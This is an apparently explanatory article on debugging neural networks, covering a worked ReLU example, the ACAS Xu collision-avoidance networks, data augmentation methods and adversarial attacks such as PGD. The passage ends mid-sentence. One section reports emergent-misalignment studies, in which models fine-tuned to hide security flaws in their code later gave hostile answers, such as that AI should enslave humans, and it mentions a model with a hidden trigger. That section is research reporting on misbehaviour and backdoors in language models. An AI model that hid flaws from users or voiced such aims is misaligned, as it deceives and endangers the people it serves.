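# Debugging neural networks: data augmentation, robustness training, exhaustive testing and formal logic compared

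## What a bug in a neural network is, and four ways to look for one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm sets using examples. Engineers use networks to recognise images, transcribe speech and control vehicles. Debugging a network means finding inputs for which its outputs are wrong, working out what causes the errors, and changing the network to remove them without introducing new ones. Programmers debug ordinary software largely by reading its code. In a trained network, there are only numbers to read, thousands in a small network and billions in a large one, and usually no single number represents a rule that someone could correct.

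Developers can add training data for the cases where a neural network fails, or search for the inputs that it handles worst and train it on those. If there are few enough possible inputs, they can test them all. Formal logic sometimes lets them prove that a network has a property for every input in a set, including untested ones.

### How a network computes

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving properties of networks, describes the standard design, in which a network consists of layers of nodes. The first layer holds the inputs, the last holds the outputs, and the layers between them are called hidden. Each hidden node multiplies every value from the previous layer by a fixed number (a weight), adds the products and a constant (a bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0,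 z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network that chooses among several answers, each output is the score for one answer, and the network picks the answer with the best score.

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. An output above zero means "clear", and any other output means "not clear". At the starting input (0.6, 0.2), the first hidden node gives ReLU(0.4) = 0.4 and the second gives ReLU(−0.2) = 0, so y = 0.4 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.5, which means "clear". At (0.6, 0.6), the first node gives ReLU(0) = 0 and the second gives ReLU(0.2) = 0.2, so y = 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which means "not clear".

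Between these two points, the output falls as fast as x2 rises until x2 reaches 0.4, where the second node switches on. From there it falls twice as fast, crossing zero at x2 = 0.55. The output of every network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is made of straight pieces like these, joined where nodes switch on or off. Two hidden nodes allow at most four combinations of on and off, which a person can check by hand, but 300 nodes allow up to 2^300.

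### Training in place of programming

People write code from specifications, whereas algorithms derive a neural network's weights from data. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) treats this difference as the main reason networks need their own debugging methods. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu illustrates the difference because it exists both as an explicit table and as a set of trained networks.

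ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft. Its seven inputs are the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees a second.

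The designers computed the right advisories in advance by modelling encounters as a decision problem under uncertainty and calculating a score for every advisory in every state of a grid. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table still took up more than two gigabytes after the designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. It held five scores for each of 120 million states. A table of that size is too large for certified aircraft computers, and their memory is still limited. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 megabytes.

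Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the table's scores. Its weights and biases started as random numbers. A loss function measured how far its outputs were from the table's scores, and the training algorithm adjusted each number slightly to reduce the loss. Training made 1,200 passes through the table and took four days. The trained network needed 2.4 megabytes but ran fifty times slower than a table lookup, so the team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Together they need about as much storage as the single large network. Each of the 45 networks in the prototype that Katz and colleagues examined has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers, and its lowest score marks the best advisory.

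The engineers chose the network's data, layout and loss rather than writing rules such as "turn left if the intruder approaches from the right", and errors can come from any of these choices. For example, an ordinary squared-error loss gave accurate scores but poor advice, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. The network trained with that loss kept the table's turning advisories in only 72–74% of the states that called for them. When Julian and colleagues penalised errors more heavily for pushing the best advisory's score towards the others, agreement rose to 90–94%.

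The networks only approximate the certified tables, which *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes as the logic the system uses in operation. The paper compares five of the small networks with such tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states marked clear of conflict, but on only 57–70% of those that require a turn. An average over all states would hide most of this gap, because the clear states fill a large part of the table. These networks and tables differ from the ones behind the 90–94%, so the two results are not directly comparable.

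### Specification, failure, fault and counterexample

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind research post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), defines a bug in a neural network as programmers define one in software, as any behaviour that departs from the specification. A specification is a condition that the outputs must meet for a given set of inputs. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) write it as "for all x, P(x) implies R(f(x))", where f is the network, P is the condition that defines the set of inputs and R is the condition that the output must meet.

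For the example network, P could be "x1 is 0.6 and x2 lies between 0.2 and 0.6", and R could be "y is above zero". Tests at x2 = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 all pass, with outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. But the specification is false, because (0.6, 0.6) satisfies P and gives an output of −0.1. Such an input is called a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a specification. If the designer had wanted "not clear" at (0.6, 0.6), the same output would have been correct.

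A failure is an output that breaks the specification or is wrong for its input, and a fault is whatever causes the failure. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same distinction and locates faults in algorithms, model design or data. In the ACAS Xu case, the wrong turning advisories were failures, and the squared-error loss was a fault that caused many of them.

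Often the fault is harder to locate. In the example network, changing the output weight on the second hidden node from −1 to −0.2 raises the output at (0.6, 0.6) to 0.06. Leaving that weight alone and raising the final constant from 0.1 to 0.25 gives 0.05. Either change removes the failure, and the arithmetic does not show which number was faulty. Sohn and colleagues ask whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, since people commit faults in code, while a network's errors emerge from training and developers expect some of them. They keep the word "fault" for convenience. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes the related point that no network is fully accurate, so a misclassified input does not by itself imply a bug.

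Much of this disagreement depends on the specification. A requirement of 97% accuracy allows individual errors, while a requirement on every input in a region allows none. Specifications can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the ACAS Xu networks broke one of their ten safety properties, but a later review judged the behaviour acceptable. Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on the tables themselves and found that four failed on at least one table, so even a perfect copy of the tables would break them. They leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as correct. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification, so every departure from it is a failure.

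### The debugging loop

Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* that testing is only the start of debugging, since developers still have to locate, understand and resolve the problems that tests reveal. Adding a final check makes debugging a loop of four steps: find a failure, locate its cause, fix it, and check for new errors.

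Finding failures is difficult because a faulty network usually keeps running. *Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of 14,227 recorded training runs with labelled faults, starts from the observation that faults often cause symptoms during training without producing an error message.

The cause of a bug may be far from its symptom. Nguyen and colleagues list nine stages of development at which a fault can enter, from setting requirements through collecting and labelling data to monitoring the finished system, and a fault at one stage can cause others at later stages. Training is the largest category in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova and colleagues, 2019), and it includes the quality of the training data, the choice of loss function and the settings of the training algorithm.

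Most fixes involve retraining, which does not always correct the intended defect, according to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025). Other methods make narrower changes. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they assume the fault lies in the data, in particular layers or in individual neurons (nodes).

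The last step looks for regression faults, which are inputs that the network handled correctly before the fix but handles wrongly after it. In the example network, the original output at (0.6, 0.7) is −0.2, or "not clear". Changing the second node's output weight to −0.2 makes the output 0.04, or "clear". If "not clear" was right, the fix has created a new error. Raising the constant to 0.25 gives −0.05 at the same point and avoids this regression, though it may cause others.

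Julian and colleagues went round the whole loop twice with the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 10 million simulated encounters as their test:

- In the first round the networks produced near mid-air collisions with a probability of 1.85 in 10,000, against 1.47 for the table. Plots of the scores pointed to a penalty in the table that created a sharp jump, which a continuous function fits badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' outputs. The rate fell to 1.56.
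- In the second round they found that the operating system for the advisories adjusts the scores at run time, and that their loss had pushed the scores too far apart for these adjustments to have much effect. They retrained the networks with the adjustments taken into account. The rate fell to 1.45, slightly better than the table.

In the final check, the networks reversed the direction of an advisory in 3.1% of encounters, down from 4.8% at the start but still above the table's 2.7%. Julian and colleagues add that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

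### What developers say they lack

Developers report getting the least help with tracing a known failure to its cause. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked people who maintain networks how they test, debug and repair them. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, but after screening they had conducted only four interviews, all with academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. The findings are therefore preliminary and not representative of the profession.

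The four interviewees used commercial dashboards that plot training measurements, print statements, and their own scripts. These tools helped them notice that something was wrong, but were much less useful for finding out why. One interviewee wanted a tool that responds to a rising test loss by suggesting a specific fix, such as a lower learning rate (smaller training steps) or more data. Another complained that tutorials teach people to build models on clean practice datasets and never explain what might go wrong. The interviewees doubted that one automatic tool could do everything, and preferred separate tools that leave the judgement to a person.

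Nguyen and colleagues compared 96 research papers on debugging with problems that developers had described in earlier interviews, and found that 70.3% of those problems had no technique aimed at them. Faults in data processing were a prominent gap. According to a study of monitoring tools presented at the software maintenance conference ICSME (2025), practitioners want recommendations for resolving problems at run time, among other improvements. Published repair methods have also had little uptake. A paper by You and colleagues cites an interview study in which practitioners distrusted results obtained under differing test conditions and feared that a fix would damage other properties of the model.

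### Which steps each approach performs

One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees had a model that was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from one ethnic group. The interviewee looked for datasets with many such names and retrained the model. This is an example of the data approach, in which developers start from a failure that somebody has already noticed and assume that the cause is a gap in the training examples.

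The other approaches start earlier, by searching for failures. Adversarial search, as Kohli and colleagues describe it, looks systematically for the inputs on which a network does worst. Robustness training then uses such inputs, or calculated limits on how bad the outputs can get, to change the weights. Exhaustive testing runs the network on every input in a finite set. This is infeasible for all possible changes to an image, but Jia and Rinard make it feasible for networks like ACAS Xu, which have few inputs, by rounding those inputs to a grid. Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations or bounds and proves that it meets the specification, returns a counterexample or, with some tools, gives no answer.

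| Approach | Find a failure | Locate the cause | Fix it | Check for new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding training data | Starts from known failures | Assumes a gap in the data | Retraining with added examples | Tests on separate data |
| Worst-case search and robustness training | Searches for the most damaging inputs | No | Training against such inputs | Repeats the search and ordinary tests |
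| Exhaustive testing | Runs every input in a finite set | No | No | Runs the whole set again |
| Formal logic | Seeks a counterexample or a proof | No | No | Repeats the proof on the changed network |

Exhaustive testing and formal logic therefore need to be combined with a method that changes the network. That method can be retraining or a direct edit to selected weights. Before making such an edit, Sohn and colleagues estimate which weights contribute most to the failure.

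## Adding training data for the cases that fail

A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training examples. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, explain that this average is an estimate of the average loss over all the inputs the network could receive, which nobody can measure directly. The estimate is only good if later inputs resemble the training examples. A network that learned to read traffic signs from photographs taken where it rarely snows may do badly on snow-covered signs, even though its training loss is low.

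Data augmentation changes which examples the average includes. Developers transform existing examples (a blurred photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog"), collect new ones like those that failed, or generate artificial ones. Adding examples of one kind of input gives that kind a larger share of the average, so training puts more weight on getting it right.

Suppose the designer of the example network wants "clear" at (0.6, 0.6), where the output is −0.1, and adds this input to 99 others that the network already handles correctly. Let the loss be zero for a correct output. For an input wrongly marked "not clear", let it be the distance of the output below zero, which is 0.1 here. The average loss over the 100 inputs is then 0.001. Adding nine more copies of the failing input raises the average to 0.0092, about nine times as much, although the network has not changed.

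The algorithm then moves each weight and bias in proportion to its effect on the loss. A single step on (0.6, 0.6), with a learning rate of 0.05, has these effects:

- The final constant rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and the output weight of the second hidden node goes from −1 to −0.99.
- The two input weights of the second node fall from 1 to 0.97, and its bias falls from −1 to −1.05.
- The first node outputs zero at this input, so its weights stay the same.

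The output at (0.6, 0.6) is now 0.04, or "clear". At (0.6, 0.7) it is −0.06, which still means "not clear". But at (0.5, 0.65) the output has risen from −0.05 to 0.09, which changes the answer to "clear". If "not clear" was right there, the step has caused a regression fault. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the original examples in the training set, because training then also corrects weight changes that cause errors on those examples.

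### What random noise can reach

In the example above, the designer already knew which input failed. The simplest augmentation adds random noise to existing inputs and keeps their labels, so it can be done without knowing which inputs fail.

Suppose the specification requires the output "clear" for every input within a perturbation radius of 0.4 around (0.6, 0.2). The original network violates it wherever x2 is at least 0.55 and x1 + x2 is at least 1.1, so noise must raise x2 by at least 0.35 to produce a failure. With a noise radius below 0.35, the network would classify every noisy copy correctly, however many a developer drew. The loss defined above would be zero on every copy, and training would not change the weights.

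At a radius of 0.4, x1 can lie between 0.2 and 1, and x2 between 0 and 0.6, since inputs cannot be negative. This rectangle has an area of 0.48, and the failures fill a strip along its upper edge with an area of about 0.024, so about 5% of samples drawn uniformly at random from the rectangle will fail. The probability that 20 samples all miss the strip is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Reducing that probability to 1% takes about 90 samples.

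Once a sample lands in the strip, training on it can help correct the network. The single step on (0.6, 0.6) happens to remove every failure in the rectangle, which a developer can confirm by checking each linear piece of the new function. Without that check, 90 passing noisy samples are good evidence that failures are rare, but they don't prove that there are none. An image has thousands of input values, and failures that depend on many of them changing in particular directions at once can be far rarer than 5%.

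### Varied transformations: AugMix

Much of the research on augmentation concerns image corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression. A standard test is ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions to the test images of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that the error of modern networks at the time rose from 22% on the ordinary images to 64% on the corrupted ones.

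Training on a few fixed corruptions tends to make a network memorise them. Long chains of random transformations give more variety, but they soon distort an image so much that its label no longer fits. AugMix is a way to get variety while staying close to the original:

1. Build three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels.
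2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results with random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the process to get a second variant.
5. Train on the original image and its label, with a penalty if the network's predictions for the original and the two variants differ.

The loss is L(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p1, p2), where y is the label, p, p1 and p2 are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two variants, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions lie from their mean on average. With two classes, cat and dog, the divergence is zero if the network gives "cat" 90% for all three images. If it gives 90% for two of them and 30% for the third, the divergence is 0.19.

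Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. They left out all training operations that overlapped with the test corruptions. Averaged over four network designs, the error on corrupted images fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5% with AugMix. Adding variety does not always help, even when every label stays correct. Two other popular augmentations, blanking out part of each image (30.2%) and pasting in a patch from another image (30.3%), did slightly worse than standard training.

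### Does training on one corruption help with others?

Networks trained on a corruption usually handle it very well, but nobody can list every corruption a deployed system will meet.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested transfer between distortions by training a common image network from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 categories. Networks trained on a single distortion outperformed human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noise types still recognised only 11–14% of images with the omitted type, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for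 a network trained on that type.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports the same pattern on ImageNet-C, with some cases of transfer but networks that are overall robust only to what they trained on. In contrast, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that properly tuned training with two kinds of random noise "generalizes surprisingly well to unseen corruptions" and matched the best earlier result on ImageNet-C.

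The findings are easier to reconcile if transfer depends on how similarly two corruptions affect the network, which may differ from how similar they look to people. Noise training helps most against corruptions that alter fine detail, according to research reviewed in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025). Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) concluded that augmentations that seemed to give general robustness worked well only because they resembled the corruptions in the benchmark.

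Newer models make transfer harder to measure, because the web pictures they train on already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such images before. To get around this, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six highly artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. They then fine-tuned a large web-trained model (continued its training) on more than 336,000 images with these distortions:

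| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The gains are large, and the model loses little accuracy on ordinary images. However, the model was trained and tested on the same six distortions, so the experiment does not measure transfer to other distortions. Li and colleagues ran it only to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified, and they advise against using the benchmark for training.

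The best recent results come from combining several sources of variety. Siedel and colleagues added artificial images from a generative model and repainted some training images in the style of random paintings. In their style-transfer method, a trained network turns the photograph and the painting into channels of numbers that describe visual features. The method then gives each channel of the photograph the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the painting. For example, if a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in the photograph, and mean 10 and standard deviation 1 in the painting, a value of 6 becomes (6 − 4)/2 × 1 + 10 = 11. A second network turns the adjusted channels back into a picture with the same shapes but different textures and colours. A classifier trained on such pictures has to rely more on shape.

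This pipeline reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but only 50.86% on the corrupted version of the harder TinyImageNet dataset. Less realistic images were sometimes more useful. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy and robustness peaked when the team restyled 40–50% of the artificial images, although restyling made the images score three to four times worse on a standard measure of similarity to real images.

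*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also describes augmentation as consistently improving robustness to corruption. However, it notes that under noise and fog, reliable features become scarcer from layer to layer, so the later layers receive less reliable information.

### Using known failures to choose the augmentation

Generic augmentation is not based on the failures of a particular network. Developers can fine-tune a deployed network on the inputs it has failed on, but there are often few of them and the network may memorise them. With two other methods, developers use the failures to decide how to transform the much larger original training set.

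The first is FSGMix, which Ren, Yu and colleagues introduce in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*. It builds on AugMix, but learns the mixing weights instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. For each failing image, it applies seven transformations (three basic operations and their combinations) and blends the results. It then adjusts the weights of the blend until the network classifies the blended image as correctly as possible, which gives one set of weights per failing image. FSGMix fits a probability distribution to these sets, draws new weights from it to make two variants of every training image, and fine-tunes the network with the same kind of consistency penalty as AugMix.

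The learned weights describe transformations that make failing images recognisable, and FSGMix applies these transformations to training images that may not have failed. The method assumes that this prepares the network for images like the failures, which is not obvious.

Ren and colleagues tested it by degrading the CIFAR-10 test images with a fixed random blend and keeping those that the network got wrong. They used 1,000 of these as known failures and the rest to measure whether the repair carried over:

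| Fine-tuning method | Known failures only | With the original training data |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| AugMix | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| FSGMix | 26.9% | 27.2% |

The figures are accuracies on similar failures not used in the repair, on which the original network scored zero by design. Guidance from the failures adds 4.6 percentage points over AugMix when only the failures are available, but less than one point when the original data are included. Even the best version leaves nearly three-quarters of the similar failures unfixed. Its accuracy was between 19% and 23% on images degraded with three other random blends.

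The second method, *DeepRepair* (2020), sorts failing images into clusters and uses style transfer to give training images the style of those clusters. If a network fails on foggy images, for instance, the method makes clear training photographs look foggy and keeps their labels. It then fine-tunes the network on the restyled images. The method needs no description of what went wrong, but it can only imitate failures that show up in an image's style. An unusual object or an odd camera angle is mostly a matter of content, which style transfer is designed to preserve.

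*DeepRepair* covers 15 corruptions and reports that a repair for one also helped with others. You et al. caution that the original evaluations of FSGMix and DeepRepair departed from standard practice, either by using test images for the repair or by evaluating on the test set when they should have used a validation set. This can make a repair look better than it would on fresh data.

### Finding groups of related failures

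Copying or collecting similar cases works best if developers know which failures belong together. An average score can hide a group of related failures. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that detects where a driver is looking. Its simulated test images rarely show a head turned fully to one side, so the system could score well overall and still fail whenever the driver looks out of a side window.

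A slice is a set of inputs that share some property, and slice discovery is the automatic search for slices on which a network does unusually badly. Most methods turn each input into a list of numbers, group inputs whose numbers are similar, and leave a person to work out what the inputs in each group have in common. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) justifies grouping on the practical grounds that engineers cannot inspect every failing image by eye.

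HUDD, the method of Fahmy and colleagues, groups failures by what happened inside the network:

1. For each failing test image, it computes heatmaps of the hidden layers, which score how much each node contributed to the wrong answer.
2. It measures the distance between every two heatmaps from the same layer and merges similar images into clusters. It then keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.
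3. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster to identify a likely cause.
4. Engineers collect or simulate a large pool of new images. HUDD picks those whose heatmaps are closest to the known failures, with a quota for each cluster.
5. People label the selected images if necessary. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare failures count as much as common ones.
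6. The network continues training on the original data together with the selected images.

HUDD sorted the gaze detector's 5,371 failures into 16 clusters. Inspecting five images from each cluster means looking at 80 images, or 1.5% of the total. In some clusters, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the direction of gaze was close to the boundary between two answers. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, but "middle centre" was not among the network's eight possible answers. More images with the existing labels cannot fix that, so the engineers would have to add a ninth answer. More data of the same kind would not have fixed the ACAS Xu networks' loss-function fault either.

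Fahmy and colleagues checked whether the clusters were meaningful by using simulated images, for which they knew settings such as head angle and eye opening. In three networks, 57–88% of the clusters matched a property the researchers had listed in advance as a plausible cause of errors. Inspection suggested causes for the others. Two clusters of misjudged head positions, for example, contained faces with visible white teeth, which none of the training images had.

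A shared property is still only a hypothesis about the cause, and retraining can test it. HUDD raised the accuracy of a network that locates facial features from 45.0% to 75.2%. But when the team labelled the same number of new images without HUDD's selection and retrained on those, accuracy rose to 73.8%. Across all six networks, HUDD beat the better of two such comparisons by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from having new data and little from knowing which failures belonged together. Even this small advantage is less impressive than it looks, because HUDD chose images for their similarity to failures in the test set and the team then measured accuracy on that same set.

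The gaze detector, already 95.95% accurate, was an exception. Both comparison methods made it slightly worse, while HUDD raised its accuracy to 96.23%. Selecting which images to add may matter more when a network has few failures left, since most new images then show cases it already handles.

### Fine-tuning language models on collected failures

Developers can repair a language model in much the same way. They collect prompts that led to bad answers, write or select better answers, and train the model further on the pairs. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss for each token in the better answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If that probability rises from 20% to 80%, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22.

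The same weights produce answers to every other prompt, so the effects can spread far beyond the collected cases. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

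A control experiment suggests that the flawed code was not enough to cause this behavior. In the control, the assistant's code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so supplying it was legitimate. The model fine-tuned on these examples showed almost none of the behavior. The model trained without that justification seems to have learned how to write flawed code and also something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw.

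In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect in other models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a small language model with half a billion parameters.

The experiments show that a test limited to the topic of the repair can miss its most serious side effects. All these datasets were harmful by design, so the results do not show that a careful set of corrections would do similar damage. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave harmful answers only if the prompt contained a particular trigger and otherwise appeared normal.

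Broad effects can also help the developer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took models that had become misaligned in this way and fine-tuned them on a few hundred harmless examples. That was enough to restore normal behaviour on their tests.

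## Searching for worst-case inputs and training against them

Random noise around (0.6, 0.2) makes the example network fail in only about one sample in 20. A developer who has access to the network's weights can instead calculate which changes to an input increase its error most. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier recognises a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a calculated change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

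Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one an attack. The terms come from computer security, but an attack can also test for faults that no enemy will exploit. Kohli and colleagues used adversarial search on agents that learn by trial and error, and found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover. Some agents navigated 3D mazes as well as people on average, but never reached the goal in a few surprisingly simple mazes.

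### Robustness within a radius

A network is robust at an input x if it gives the correct answer for every input within the perturbation radius ε of x. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which means the attack can change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files. For ImageNet, the radius is usually 4/255.

Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers measure robust accuracy by counting the test inputs on which their attacks fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since stronger, undiscovered attacks may exist.

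*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a network as robust if it gives the same answer to any two inputs within a set radius of each other. A network that gave every input the same answer would pass, so a definition meant for debugging must include the correct label. It also needs a sensible radius, because a tiny one tests almost nothing and within a very large one the right answer may change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, in which an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

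Mądry and colleagues also write robustness as a training objective:

min over θ of E [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, c) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, x is an input, c is its correct label, δ is the change to the input, L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs. The objective replaces the ordinary loss at each example with the highest loss anywhere within ε of it. The attack searches for this inner maximum, and training adjusts θ to minimize its average. If the worst loss around an example is small enough, no allowed change can cause an error there. For most networks, however, nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly.

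### Following the gradient to a failure

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient once and moves every input value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

If the loss were a straight-line function within the radius, this would be the exact worst case. Since it usually bends, a stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

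x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Developers often use random restarts, which means running PGD several times from random points within the radius.

The example network shows why restarts matter. The specification again requires the output "clear" for every input within 0.4 of (0.6, 0.2). The loss from the previous section is zero for every correct output, so the attack has no slope to follow. A suitable loss is −y, which rises as the output y falls.

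1. At (0.6, 0.2), only the first hidden node is on. Lowering x1 and raising x2 both reduce y, so the one-step attack moves each by 0.4 and lands at (0.2, 0.6).
2. There, both hidden nodes output zero and y = 0.1, which still means "clear". The gradient is zero, so further steps go nowhere.
3. Smaller steps don't help. Two steps of 0.1 lead from the start to (0.4, 0.4), where both nodes again output zero and y is again 0.1.
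4. A restart at (0.8, 0.5) begins with both nodes on and y = 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1. The two effects of x1 cancel out, while raising x2 lowers y twice as fast as it did at (0.6, 0.2). One step of 0.1 reaches (0.8, 0.6), where y = 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1. This is a counterexample.

A developer who stopped after the third step would wrongly conclude that the network met the specification. In this rectangle, PGD reaches a failure from every starting point where x1 + x2 is above 1, which is 37.5% of the area. Ten random restarts therefore reduce the chance of missing the failures to about 1%, while random noise needs about 90 samples to do the same. Using the gradient saves little computation with two inputs, because each restart takes several steps, but with thousands of inputs it can determine whether the search succeeds at all, because one gradient calculation gives a direction for every input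 value.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not rule out rare, isolated inputs with a much higher loss. Measured robustness also depends heavily on the strength of the attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

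Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack to make such scores comparable. It is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. Some use gradients (white-box attacks), and the rest use only the network's outputs (black-box attacks). An input counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. A black-box search can leave the flat region around (0.2, 0.6) because it doesn't need a slope.

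RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, also invites attacks tailored to particular networks and ranks each network by its lowest known accuracy under attack. One entry's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when the evaluators added adversarial images they had made for the network on which the entry was based.

### How weak attacks misled early defences

At (0.2, 0.6), the attack failed because the gradient had vanished, even though counterexamples existed nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it misled much of the early work on defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

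Some defences masked the gradient by cleaning up the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient from one run was misleading for the next, or chained together so many calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. Athalye and colleagues overcame each kind of masking. For a cleaning step, they ran the defended network normally but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, which is nearly true because the step is designed to preserve the picture. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the defences and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it did not rely on masking, and kept an accuracy of 47%.

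Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that should make a developer suspicious. The example network shows two of them when a developer tests it only with the one-step attack from (0.6, 0.2):

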